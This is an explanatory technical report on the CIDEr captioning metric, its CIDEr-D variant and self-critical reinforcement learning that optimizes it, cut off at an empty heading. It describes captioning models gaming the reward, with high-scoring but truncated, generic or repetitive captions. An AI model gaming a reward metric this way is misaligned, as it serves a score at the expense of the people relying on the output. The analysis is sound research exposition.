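# CIDEr optimization in image captioning and the faulty captions it produced

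## Image captioning and how CIDEr scores a caption

Image captioning means generating a sentence that describes a picture, such as "a dog asleep on a sofa". It combines computer vision and language generation, and one obvious use is telling blind and partially sighted people what an image on a web page shows. Early systems filled in hand-written templates or reused the caption of a similar picture. Around 2014 and 2015, neural networks replaced these systems, and researchers began to compare their models on a shared leaderboard.

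The score that came to matter most on that leaderboard was CIDEr (Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation), which measures how closely a generated caption matches captions that people wrote for the same image. From 2016 on, researchers also used the CIDEr score as the reward in reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries out outputs and receives a numerical reward for each. Scores rose sharply, but many of the new captions stopped in the middle of a phrase, would have fitted plenty of other images just as well, or drew on a smaller vocabulary than before. These faults follow fairly directly from what CIDEr counts and what it leaves out. This section first describes the data and the models CIDEr was built to judge, then the metric itself.

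### The COCO captions

Nearly all of this work used one dataset, Microsoft COCO Captions, usually called COCO. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) described how they made it in a paper titled *Microsoft COCO Captions*. The collectors wanted pictures of several things in ordinary surroundings, so they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pairs drawn from 80 object categories and for various kinds of scene. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs, then wrote the captions. Their instructions were to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details and write at least eight words. They were not to begin with "There is", give people proper names, or guess at what had happened earlier or what somebody might be saying.

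Each image has five such captions, each from a different person. CIDEr scores a generated caption by comparing it with these reference captions. Given those instructions, the reference captions are predictably similar in form. In *CIDEr-R*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021) found that they average 10.5 words, with a standard deviation of only 2.2.

The official release has 82,783 training images, 40,504 validation images and 40,775 test images. The organizers keep the references for the test images private, to make it harder to tune a system to them. Research groups can upload their captions to an evaluation server a limited number of times to get scores. Besides CIDEr, the server reports three older metrics from machine translation and text summarization. BLEU measures what share of the caption's word sequences occur in the references. ROUGE measures how much of the references the caption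 recovers, and METEOR aligns the caption's words with those of a reference, allowing for synonyms and shared stems. The server scores the caption for every test image against five references. It also scores the captions for a random 5,000 of those images against forty references, because many automatic metrics match human judgments better when they have more references.

For everyday experiments, researchers needed a test set they could score themselves, and they adopted the one from *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (Karpathy and Li, 2014). That paper set aside 5,000 images for validation and 5,000 for testing from the 123,287 official training and validation images, which leaves 113,287 for training. The division was known as the Karpathy split by the time of *Exploring Explicit and Implicit Visual Relationships for Image Captioning* (2021), and *SuperCap*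 (2025) still reports results on it. Leaderboard and Karpathy-split results come from different images, so a comparison between papers only makes sense when both report results on the same test set.

### Training and decoding

The typical captioning model of the period had two parts. An encoder network turned the image into a list of numbers, and a decoder network then produced the caption one word at a time. At each step, the decoder assigned a probability to every word in its vocabulary, based on the image and the words so far. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, dropped every word that occurred fewer than five times in the training captions, which left only 10,096. The vocabulary also included an end token, a special symbol that the model emitted to finish the caption.

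The standard way to train such a model is cross-entropy training, in which the model learns to predict each next word of a human caption. For a human caption $w^*_1, \dots, w^*_T$ the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w^*_t \mid w^*_1, \dots, w^*_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and the image is an input throughout. If the person wrote "a clock tower" and the model, having seen "a clock", gave "tower" a probability of 0.5, that step adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.05 it adds 3.0. Training nudges the parameters so that the sum over all captions falls. In Karpathy and Li's version the last thing that the model must predict, after the final human word, is the end token, so the model learns from people where a sentence stops as well as which words go into it.

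The loss measures how well a model predicts each word given the correct preceding words, while the leaderboard scores whole captions that the model generates on its own. Researchers could not simply replace the loss with CIDEr, because CIDEr counts whole words. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the score unchanged, so it provides no useful gradient for ordinary training. Self-critical sequence training, covered in the next section, avoids this problem.

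A trained captioning model gives probabilities for the next word, and a decoding method uses them to build a sentence. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at every step until it reaches the end token. According to *From Show to Tell* (2021), a survey of the field, its main drawback is that an early mistake stays in the caption and later words build on it. Beam search partly addresses this. At each step, it extends the $k$ most probable partial captions and keeps the best $k$ of the results, and at the end it outputs the most probable caption. With $k = 1$, it is the same as greedy decoding. Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability, so the caption varies from one run to the next. It matters mainly for training.

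Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) found in *Show and Tell* that a wider beam does not always produce better captions. They first used a beam of 20, and reducing it to 1 lowered BLEU by two points. When they tried sizes in between for their entry to the 2015 COCO captioning challenge, 3 worked best. They reasoned that a more thorough search for the most probable caption should only improve results, unless the model had overfitted or the probability it was trained to maximize did not match human judgement. About 80 per cent of the captions were word-for-word copies of training captions with the wide beam, compared with about 60 per cent with the narrow one.

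Vinyals and colleagues used CIDEr to select their settings, including the beam size, because the challenge organizers had chosen it to rank the teams. They also considered it the metric closest to human judgement. Researchers were therefore tuning models to CIDEr before anybody made it a training reward.

### Why agreement among people was the target

In *CIDEr*, Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) set out to improve on the metrics then in use. Several studies had found that BLEU and ROUGE agreed only weakly with human judgement of captions. Collecting human ratings was slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and it was unclear what to ask the raters. Researchers had collected separate ratings for qualities such as grammar, accuracy and coverage of what matters in the picture, but they had no good rule for combining them.

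Asking people which of two captions was better also had a problem. Vedantam and colleagues noticed that judges often chose the longer caption, while people asked to describe the picture themselves wrote something short and plain. As they put it, what humans like often differs from what is "human-like".

The CIDEr paper defines a good caption as one that resembles what most people would write for the image, which is why the metric is called "consensus-based." One example photograph in the paper shows a shaggy, horned cow in a field. "A cow is standing in a field" is close to the consensus, and "This horned creature is getting his picture taken" is far from it, though both are true and the second is arguably more fun to read. The appeal of this definition is that nobody has to decide how to weigh grammar against accuracy. The captions people write are mostly grammatical and accurate, so a caption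 that resembles them is likely to be both.

Because CIDEr rewards captions close to what most people would write, it tends to favor ordinary ones, a problem that recurs in later sections of this report. Vedantam and colleagues told the workers who wrote their reference captions that a good description should help others pick the image out from a collection of similar ones, but the metric doesn't check whether a caption does this.

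### From n-grams to a score

CIDEr scores a caption using n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words. "A clock tower" contains three 1-grams ("a", "clock", "tower"), two 2-grams ("a clock", "clock tower") and one 3-gram. CIDEr uses n-grams of one to four words. Single words show whether the caption mentions the right things, and longer n-grams capture some grammar and some of the relations between those things. The original version first reduces each word to its stem, so "fishes" and "fishing" both become "fish".

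Next comes a weight for each n-gram. A caption that shares the word "a" with a reference has shown nothing about the image, and a caption that shares "elephant" has shown a good deal. CIDEr expresses the difference with a weighting scheme from document search that goes by the name of TF-IDF, for "term frequency, inverse document frequency". For an n-gram $\omega_k$ in a sentence $s$, the weight is

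$$g_k(s) = \frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)} \; \log \frac{|I|}{d_k}.$$

Here $h_k(s)$ is the number of times the n-gram occurs in the sentence, and the sum below it is the total for all n-grams in the sentence. $|I|$ is the number of images in the collection, and $d_k$ is the number of those images with at least one reference caption containing the n-gram. If the n-gram appears in the references for every image, the fraction inside the logarithm is 1 and the weight is zero. The weight is highest when the n-gram appears in the references for only one image.

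The weight of a phrase therefore depends on the other images in the collection. Vedantam's published evaluation code includes a warning that a collection with only one image will always score zero, because every phrase then occurs in the captions for every image in the collection. Scoring a single image requires document counts from a larger set, and the code comes with counts from the COCO validation images for that purpose.

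With the weights in hand, each sentence becomes a list of numbers, one per n-gram, and CIDEr compares two sentences by the cosine of the angle between their lists. The cosine multiplies the two weights of every n-gram that the sentences share, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both lists. It is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when the sentences share nothing of any weight. Because the division takes in every n-gram of both sentences, a caption loses by adding things that no reference mentions and also by omitting things that they do. For a candidate caption $c$ with $m$ references $s_1, \dots, s_m$, and for one n-gram length $n$,

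$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c, S) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c) \cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c) \rVert \, \lVert g^n(s_j) \rVert}.$$

The score takes the average over the references and not the best match among them. METEOR and some forms of ROUGE take the maximum, so that one lucky resemblance is enough. Under CIDEr a caption does best by lying somewhere in the middle of all the references. The final step averages over the four n-gram lengths:

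$$\text{CIDEr}(c, S) = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{n=1}^{4} \text{CIDEr}_n(c, S).$$

Vedantam and colleagues also tested variants of CIDEr. Scoring a caption by its best-matching reference matched human judgement slightly less well, as did combining the four n-gram lengths differently. Removing the rarity weights reduced agreement significantly.

### How they tested it against people

To test CIDEr, Vedantam and colleagues needed human judgments of consensus, which they collected indirectly. Workers saw three sentences without the image and chose which of two candidate captions was more similar to the third sentence, a reference caption. Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The researchers repeated the comparison with every available reference for the image, and the candidate that was chosen for more of the references became the human choice. A metric was correct on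 a pair if it gave that candidate the higher score.

"CIDEr: Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation" describes a pilot study to find out how many reference captions each image needs. The pilot collected 120 sentences for each of 50 images, and a version of CIDEr that used only single words kept improving until it had about 50 references per image. Existing datasets had at most five, so the paper introduced two new ones with 50 captions per image: PASCAL-50S, with 1,000 photographs, and ABSTRACT-50S, with 500 cartoon scenes made of clip art.

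The PASCAL-50S test used 4,000 pairs of candidate captions, 1,000 of each of four kinds. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each metric gave the higher score to the caption that people chose.

| Pair of candidates | BLEU-4 | ROUGE | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human captions for the image | 64.8 | 66.3 | 65.2 | 71.8 |
| A human caption for the image, a human caption for another image | 97.7 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
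| A human caption, a machine caption | 93.8 | 95.8 | 96.4 | 92.1 |
| Two machine captions | 63.6 | 64.4 | 67.7 | 72.2 |

Overall, CIDEr agreed with people on 84 per cent of pairs in both datasets. The highest achievable agreement is below 100 per cent because people do not fully agree with one another. When one set of workers tried to predict the verdict of another, using half the references each, they were right on 90 per cent of the photograph pairs and 83 per cent of the clip art pairs. Under the same conditions, CIDEr scored 82 per cent on both.

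CIDEr was a real advance on the older metrics, but its 84 per cent for photographs overstates how well it ranks captioning systems. That figure averages four kinds of pair, one of which tests only whether a metric can tell a caption for the right image from a caption for the wrong one, which every metric can do. Ranking systems means comparing two machine captions, and CIDEr was right on 72 per cent of those pairs, against 50 per cent for chance. On pairs of a human and a machine caption, it did worst of the four metrics. These figures also come from 48 references per image, roughly ten times what COCO has for most of its images. With only five references, METEOR beat CIDEr on the photographs, though CIDEr was ahead on the clip art.

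The machine captions in the test came from five systems that predate neural captioning models, and none had been tuned to score well on CIDEr. CIDEr ranked the systems almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.98 between the shares of contests each system won under CIDEr and under human judgment, although it disagreed with people on the order of the two most similar systems. This was good evidence that CIDEr could tell apart captions that weren't written to score well on it, but it wasn't evidence about captions from a model trained to raise its CIDEr score.

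### CIDEr-D and the attempt to stop gaming

Vedantam and colleagues anticipated this in a short section on "gameability", where they note that an algorithm optimized for a particular metric may produce sentences that score high but that people judge to be poor. Chen and colleagues use the word "gaming" in the same sense. Vedantam and colleagues also proposed CIDEr-D, a version of the metric designed to be harder to game, and the COCO server adopted it. The "CIDEr" scores that later papers report on COCO are nearly always CIDEr-D scores.

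It changes three things. It drops the stemming, because with stems a caption could use the wrong tense or the wrong plural at no cost. It adds a penalty for length, because under plain CIDEr a caption could sometimes gain by repeating its surest words over a long sentence. And it limits the credit for repetition, because a length penalty alone would leave an obvious way out: repeat a safe phrase until the caption is exactly as long as the references. The formula for one n-gram length becomes

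$$\text{CIDEr-D}_n(c, S) = \frac{10}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-\frac{(l(c) - l(s_j))^2}{2\sigma^2}} \cdot \frac{\min\!\big(g^n(c),\, g^n(s_j)\big) \cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c) \rVert \, \lVert g^n(s_j) \rVert},$$

where $l$ is the length of a sentence in words and $\sigma = 6$. As before, the full score is the average over $n = 1$ to $4$.

The $\min$, which Vedantam and colleagues call clipping, limits the credit a caption gets for repetition. Suppose that a reference consists of the words "clock" and "tower", once each, and that a model produces "clock tower clock tower clock tower". For single words, the plain cosine similarity is 1 whatever the two words' weights, because both lists point in the same direction. With clipping, the numerator counts each word only once while the denominator still counts all three occurrences, so the similarity falls to a third.

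The exponential factor is a length penalty shaped like a Gaussian (bell curve). It equals 1 when the caption and reference have the same number of words. It falls to 0.986 when the caption is one word longer or shorter, 0.88 at three words, 0.61 at six and 0.25 at ten. The penalty is mild for small differences and depends only on the number of words, so a caption that would otherwise be too short can raise this factor by adding any filler. This is relevant to the captions that end mid-phrase.

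The length penalty also depends on the difference in words, not on the proportion. Dos Santos and colleagues objected that a gap of ten words means something different for a reference of 12 words than for one of 60, yet CIDEr-D penalizes both equally. This hardly matters on COCO, where the references cluster tightly around ten words. It mattered for their own dataset of Portuguese image descriptions from Instagram, which has a single reference per image and an average length of 37.8 words. They proposed a variant, CIDEr-R, that divides the squared difference by the squared length of the reference and adds a separate penalty for repeated words. When they repeated the PASCAL-50S test, CIDEr-R and CIDEr-D performed about equally. The only clear difference was on pairs of machine captions with a single reference, where CIDEr-R was ahead by 1.2 per cent.

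The human validation described above was for plain CIDEr. Vedantam and colleagues reported that CIDEr-D ranks sentences much as CIDEr does, with a rank correlation of 0.94, and that it resists gaming better. They supported the second claim with the reasoning behind the formula, and had no system trained to exploit the metric to test it against.

### Why scores can exceed 100

Vedantam and colleagues included the factor of 10 in the formula only to make CIDEr-D scores about the same size as those of other metrics. Neither the cosine nor the length factor can exceed 1, so CIDEr-D scores range from 0 to 10.

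Captioning papers then multiply the score by 100, as they do with BLEU, but only BLEU becomes a percentage. The maximum CIDEr-D score becomes 1,000. Chen and colleagues collected an extra human caption for each test image, compared it with the other five, and reported a CIDEr-D score of 0.854, which Vinyals and colleagues print as 85.4. A score of 100 has no special significance on this scale, and Rennie and colleagues were still far below the maximum when they improved the best result on the COCO server from 104.9 to 114.7. A score of 114.7 means that the average similarity between a caption and a reference, with clipping and the length penalty applied, was about 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1.

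Such low similarities are normal. Two people who describe the same picture seldom share many runs of three or four words, and those runs have half the weight in the score. The differences that researchers argued over are also small on this scale. In one of Rennie and colleagues' comparisons, a model trained with cross-entropy scored 90.9 with greedy decoding and 94.0 with beam search, which is a change in average similarity from 0.0909 to 0.0940.

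### A worked example

Take a collection of four images with two reference captions each.

| Image | Reference captions |
|---|---|
| 1 | "a clock tower with a flag"; "a tall clock tower" |
| 2 | "a man with a dog"; "a man walks a dog" |
| 3 | "a cake with a candle"; "a cake on a plate" |
| 4 | "a train on a bridge"; "a red train" |

The first step is to compute the rarity weights, using natural logarithms. The word "a" appears in the references of all four images, so its weight is $\ln(4/4) = 0$. The word "with" and the phrase "with a" each appear in the references of three images, so each has a weight of $\ln(4/3) = 0.288$. Every word or phrase that contains "clock", "tower", "tall" or "flag" appears only in the references of the first image and has a weight of $\ln 4 = 1.386$.

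The example scores two captions for image 1. "A tall tower with a flag" is a decent description, while "a man with a dog" describes another image. The calculation follows the code in xmodaler, an open-source library, which uses plain n-gram counts where the formula above divides by the number of n-grams in the sentence. The formula doesn't specify a weight for an n-gram that occurs in no reference, such as "tall tower". The code gives it the same weight as an n-gram that occurs in the references for only one image.

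For single words, the decent caption and the first reference share "tower", "flag" and "with" (and "a", which has zero weight). Each shared word contributes the product of its weights in the two sentences: $1.386^2 = 1.922$ for "tower", the same for "flag", and $0.288^2 = 0.083$ for "with". The sum is 3.926. Each sentence has three words of weight 1.386 and one of weight 0.288, so each list of weights has length $\sqrt{3 \times 1.922 + 0.083} = 2.418$, and the similarity is $3.926 / 2.418^2 = 0.671$. The same calculation gives the other entries in the next table. Clipping has no effect here because no word or phrase with nonzero weight repeats within a sentence.

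| Caption and reference | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | Average | Length factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a tall tower with a flag", first reference | 0.671 | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.503 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| "a tall tower with a flag", second reference | 0.662 | 0.287 | 0 | 0 | 0.237 | 0.946 | 0.224 |
| "a man with a dog", first reference | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.986 | 0.007 |
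| "a man with a dog", second reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.986 | 0 |

The last step is to average the scores for the two references and multiply by 10. The decent caption gets 3.63 and the wrong one gets 0.036, which papers would print as 363 and 3.6. CIDEr correctly scores the decent caption higher here, by a factor of about a hundred. Both scores would be far lower on real data, where references are longer and more varied.

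The caption "a man with a dog" still scores above zero for a picture of a clock tower, because "with" and "with a" also appear in the references, though nothing about a man or a dog does. A phrase used for most images has a low weight, but the weight is zero only if the phrase occurs for every image. The gap between common and rare phrases is wider in a large collection. Among 113,287 images, a phrase that occurs for one image in five has a weight of $\ln 5 = 1.6$, and a phrase that occurs for only one image has a weight of 11.6. A match multiplies the phrase's weight in the caption by its weight in the reference, so the common phrase contributes about a fiftieth as much as the rare one.

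The phrase "with a" has little weight by itself, but it can add more to the score as part of a longer n-gram. "Tower with a" occurs for only one image in the example, so it has the full weight of 1.386, the same as "clock tower". When the decent caption is compared with the first reference, "with a" contributes about 0.01 of the 2-gram similarity of 0.505, while "tower with a" contributes half of the 3-gram similarity of 0.500. A common phrase can therefore count as much as anything else in the caption when it follows a rare word, provided the references contain the same sequence.

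## Self-critical sequence training and the scores it produced

Gradient descent can't optimize CIDEr directly, because a tiny change in the model's parameters seldom changes the caption, and therefore the score. If a model gives "tower" a probability of 0.50 and "building" 0.40, greedy decoding still picks "tower" after a small update raises "building" to 0.41. The score changes only when a different word becomes the most probable, and then it changes abruptly.

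Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by optimizing the average score of captions that the model samples at random. A small change in the probabilities only slightly changes how often each caption comes up, so the average changes smoothly. If a model produces a caption that scores 1.2 on 30 per cent of tries and one that scores 0.8 on the rest, its average is 0.92. At 31 per cent, the average is 0.924.

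### The REINFORCE gradient

Let $r(w)$ be the CIDEr-D score of a caption $w$ for the image at hand. The average score is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_w p_\theta(w)\, r(w).$$

Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, so the gradient is $\sum_w r(w) \nabla_\theta p_\theta(w)$. Nobody can compute that sum directly, because it runs over every possible caption. With the vocabulary of 10,096 words that Rennie and colleagues used, there are about $10^{40}$ captions of ten words alone. But the gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, which means that $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$, and the sum becomes

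$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_w p_\theta(w)\, r(w)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p_\theta}\big[\, r(w)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w) \,\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own captions, so it can be estimated from a few samples, or even one. The estimate uses the score's value but not its gradient. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

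The factor $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w)$ points in the direction that makes the sampled caption more probable. Cross-entropy training computes the same quantity for a human caption, so a REINFORCE step is a cross-entropy step on the model's own caption, scaled by the score.

### Why a baseline is free

A single sample gives a noisy estimate. CIDEr-D scores are never negative, so the rule above raises the probability of every caption that it samples, bad ones included, and simply raises good ones more. This comes out right on average, since probabilities have to add up to 1, but individual steps can be far off. The usual remedy is to subtract a fixed number $b$, the baseline, from the score:

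$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p_\theta}\big[\, (r(w) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w) \,\big].$$

The subtraction leaves the average unchanged, because the part that it takes away is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w) \,\big] = b \sum_w \nabla_\theta p_\theta(w) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_w p_\theta(w) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The only condition is that $b$ must not depend on the sampled caption, though it may depend on the image and the current state of the model.

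A toy model shows how a baseline reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. The model can write only two captions, A and B, and has a single parameter $\theta$, with $p(A) = e^\theta / (1 + e^\theta)$. At $\theta = 0$ each caption has probability 0.5, and the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Caption A scores 1.0 and B scores 1.2. Without a baseline, a sample of A gives a gradient estimate of 0.5 and a sample of B gives −0.6. Their average, −0.05, is the correct gradient, which slightly lowers the probability of A. But the estimate from A, which is sampled half the time, has the wrong sign, and both estimates are at least ten times too large in magnitude. With a baseline of 1.1, a sample of A gives $-0.1 \times 0.5 = -0.05$ and a sample of B gives $0.1 \times -0.5 = -0.05$, so either sample gives the correct gradient.

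### MIXER

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) were the first to train text generators this way, in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, which covered summarization, translation and image captioning. They objected to cross-entropy training because its loss doesn't match the reported metric and because it trains the model only on human text. When the model later continues from its own words, it can reach contexts that were absent from its training data, a problem they named exposure bias. Training on captions sampled from the model addresses both problems.

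Plain REINFORCE from a random start failed in all the experiments that introduced MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce). A random model chooses from about ten thousand words at each step, so it almost never produces a caption that earns any reward. MIXER therefore begins with cross-entropy training. It then trains the last two or three words of each sentence with REINFORCE and the rest with cross-entropy, moving the boundary back two or three words at a time until REINFORCE covers the whole sentence. A small extra model predicts the future reward from the decoder's internal state, and this prediction serves as the baseline.

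Ranzato and colleagues used BLEU and ROUGE, not CIDEr, as rewards. On COCO captions, MIXER raised BLEU-4 (BLEU with sequences of up to four words) from 27.8 to 29.2 with greedy decoding. The gain was modest, but nearly all later work kept the practice of training first with cross-entropy and then with a reward.

### One step of self-critical training

Self-critical sequence training, or SCST, replaces MIXER's learned baseline with the score of the model's own greedy caption. A training step for one image goes like this:

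1. The model samples a caption $w^s$, drawing each word at random according to its probability.
2. The model also produces its greedy caption $\hat{w}$, the one it would output in actual use.
3. The CIDEr-D code scores both captions against the image's reference captions.
4. The difference $r(w^s) - r(\hat{w})$ becomes the weight on every word of the sampled caption.

In symbols, let $s_t$ be the list of raw numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, that the model turns into probabilities at step $t$. The gradient of the loss with respect to them is

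$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_t} = \big(r(w^s) - r(\hat{w})\big)\,\big(p_\theta(w_t) - 1_{w^s_t}\big),$$

where $p_\theta(w_t)$ is the list of probabilities and $1_{w^s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the sampled word and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose the greedy caption for a picture of a clock tower is "a clock tower in a city" and the sampled caption is "a tall clock tower with a flag", with made-up scores of 0.90 and 1.20. The weight is then $1.20 - 0.90 = 0.30$. If the model gave "clock" a probability of 0.60 and "tall" 0.05 after the first "a", the gradient is $0.30 \times (0.05 - 1) = -0.285$ for "tall" and $0.30 \times 0.60 = 0.18$ for "clock". Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so "tall" becomes more probable in that position and "clock" less probable. If the sample had scored 0.70, the weight would have been −0.20, the gradients would have changed sign, and "tall" would have become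 less probable. If the sample is identical to the greedy caption, the weight is zero and the sample does not change the model.

The greedy baseline is valid because it doesn't depend on which caption the model sampled. It needs no extra model, only one more pass through the decoder. It also ties training to what users will see, because a sampled caption gets a positive weight only if it scores higher than the caption the model would currently output. Rennie and colleagues found that most samples scored well below the greedy caption in the first epoch, which made the gradients noisier than MIXER's at that stage, though they were generally less noisy.

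They first trained the model with cross-entropy, sometimes feeding it its own previous word instead of the human one, with a probability that rose to 0.25. They kept the version with the best CIDEr on the validation images and continued training it with SCST at a tenth of the initial learning rate. MIXER's gradual switch from the end of the sentence brought little or no benefit on COCO, so their attention models trained on whole captions from the start of the SCST stage. The reward had to count the end token as a word, or the model learned to end captions with fragments such as "with a".

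### What the scores gained

Rennie and colleagues tested four models on the 5,000 test images of the Karpathy split. The simplest, FC-2K, gives the decoder a single list of 2,048 numbers for the whole picture, and FC-15K gives it a list of 15,360. The two attention models, Att2in and Att2all, reweight the regions of the picture for each word. The table shows CIDEr scores for the best of four training runs of each model.

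| Model | Cross-entropy, greedy | SCST, greedy | Cross-entropy, beam search | SCST, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-2K | 90.9 | 106.3 | 94.0 | 106.3 |
| FC-15K | 94.1 | 106.4 | 96.1 | 106.6 |
| Att2in | 99.0 | 111.3 | 101.3 | 111.4 |
| Att2all | 97.9 | 113.7 | 99.4 | 114.0 |

With greedy decoding, FC-2K gains 15.4 points and the best attention model, Att2all, gains 15.8. Both figures slightly overstate SCST's benefit. Beam search raises the cross-entropy version of FC-2K by 3 points but doesn't improve the SCST version, so the gain is 12.3 when each uses its best decoding setting. Rennie's group deliberately cut Att2all's cross-entropy training short so that it would try more varied captions early in the SCST stage, so its cross-entropy score of 97.9 is probably lower than it could have reached. Att2in had the full cross-entropy training, and SCST raises its score from 99.0 to 111.3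 with greedy decoding and from 101.3 to 111.4 with beam search. A fair estimate of SCST's benefit is 10 to 12 points.

Most of that gain comes from using CIDEr as the reward, and little comes from the greedy baseline. Over four runs of Att2all, REINFORCE without a baseline averaged 110.4, REINFORCE with MIXER's learned baseline 113.2, and SCST 113.8. Replacing the learned baseline with the greedy one therefore accounts for about a twentieth of the gain over the cross-entropy model. SCST's main attraction was that it was simpler.

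The CIDEr score of 114.7 on the COCO server, against a previous best of 104.9 in April 2017, came from an ensemble that combined the predictions of four Att2all models trained from different random starts. The ensemble also beat the previous best on the other metrics, but by less. CIDEr, which was the reward in training, rose by 9 per cent, while BLEU-4 rose from 34.3 to 35.2, ROUGE from 55.2 to 56.3 and METEOR from 26.6 to 27.0, which are gains of 1.5 to 3 per cent.

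Zhang, Sung and colleagues (2017), an outside group, soon got a similar result in *Actor-Critic Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. Their own version of SCST, built on a different model, raised CIDEr-D from 100.7 to 114.0 on 4,051 held-out COCO images.

It is less clear how much better the captions read. Rennie and colleagues looked through their output and found that all their systems performed about equally well on ordinary COCO images, but differed on photographs of objects in odd places, from a separate dataset. For a photograph of a boat in a street, the best caption from the cross-entropy ensemble of Att2in models was "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it", while the SCST ensemble produced the plainly better "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building". For another photograph, the SCST ensemble's first choice was "a red car is in the water with a city", which names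 the right objects but joins them oddly. The researchers picked these few examples, and nobody rated the captions blind.

### Training on other metrics

Rennie and colleagues trained FC-2K separately with each of the four COCO server metrics, including CIDEr, as the reward, and scored every version on all four. All the results below are for greedy decoding.

| Score on | Cross-entropy only | Trained on CIDEr | Trained on BLEU | Trained on ROUGE | Trained on METEOR |
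|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 90.9 | 106.3 | 94.4 | 97.7 | 80.5 |
| BLEU-4 | 28.6 | 31.9 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 25.3 |
| ROUGE | 52.3 | 54.3 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 51.3 |
| METEOR | 24.1 | 25.5 | 24.6 | 24.5 | 25.9 |

Each metric is highest for the model trained on it, as expected. The field settled on CIDEr because training on it also raised the other three scores, and the CIDEr-trained model came second on each of them. Rewards that combined several metrics did not beat the all-round result of CIDEr alone.

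Training on METEOR, by contrast, raised the METEOR score by 1.8 points but lowered CIDEr by more than 10, to 80.5, and left BLEU and ROUGE below the cross-entropy model's scores. Ranzato and colleagues had seen the same effect in summarization, where a model trained on ROUGE scored 5.8 on BLEU and one trained with cross-entropy scored 8.2. Optimizing one text metric can make text worse by other metrics, and a table like this one is an easy way to catch it.

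CIDEr passed the test up to a point. But all four metrics compare a caption's words with the same five reference captions, so a model that moves closer to the typical wording of those captions will usually gain on several metrics at once. None of them measures whether a caption would fit a different picture equally well, or the vocabulary used across the whole test set, so this comparison can't reveal faults that all four share.

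### Better baselines and credit for single words

In the clock tower example, all seven words of the sampled caption got the same weight of +0.30, so "with" and "a" counted as much as "tall". Zhang and colleagues objected that words don't contribute equally to a sentence, and they trained a second network, a critic, to predict the final score from the image and the words so far. Each word then gets credit according to how the final score compares with the prediction at that point. On the same image features, their method reached 116.2 and their version of SCST reached 114.0. But the critic needs its own training, and when they started both networks from scratch, neither gave the other anything useful to learn from.

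Gao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Self-critical n-step Training for Image Captioning*, kept the word-level credit and dropped the critic. This is possible because nothing random happens between one word and the next in captioning. Once the model has chosen a word, the next state is the old text plus that word, so the word's credit is the expected final score just after it minus the expected final score just before it. They estimate each expected score by having the model complete the caption at random from that point, for instance five times, and averaging the scores. Because these estimates are noisy, they compare points several words apart and give the words in between the same credit. They report higher scores than both SCST and the learned critics. Rennie and colleagues had tried a similar word-by-word baseline and found no significant gain on COCO, so the benefit seems to depend on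 the details of the method.

The change that stuck was simpler. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, sampled $K$ captions for each image and used the average score of the other samples as the baseline for each one:

$$b_k = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq k} r(w^j).$$

The samples are independent, so the baseline is valid. If five captions score 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, the baseline for the best is the average of the other four, 0.925, and its weight is +0.375. The worst gets −0.375, and the middle one gets zero. With the greedy caption as the baseline, all five weights could easily have been negative, because the greedy caption usually scores higher than a random sample. Luo found that the gradients varied less from one batch of images to the next than under SCST throughout training. The method is also slightly faster, since it needs no greedy caption.

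Luo compared the two methods on four model designs, with five sampled captions per image for each method. The new baseline raised CIDEr by 0.8 for the simplest model, 2.1 for Att2in, 1.2 for UpDown and 3.0 for a Transformer, from 126.6 to 129.6. The most careful test used five pairs of UpDown models with longer training, each pair starting from the same cross-entropy model. The new baseline scored higher in all five pairs, but its average gain was only 0.6, from 127.3 to 127.9. Luo's own run of Att2in with ordinary SCST scored 117.4, six points more than Rennie's group got for a model of that name, so other details of the set-up can matter much more than the baseline.

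Averaging over too few captions doesn't improve on the greedy baseline. When Luo used a single extra sample as the baseline, UpDown scored 122.1, slightly below the 122.7 it reached with the greedy caption.

### The standard second stage

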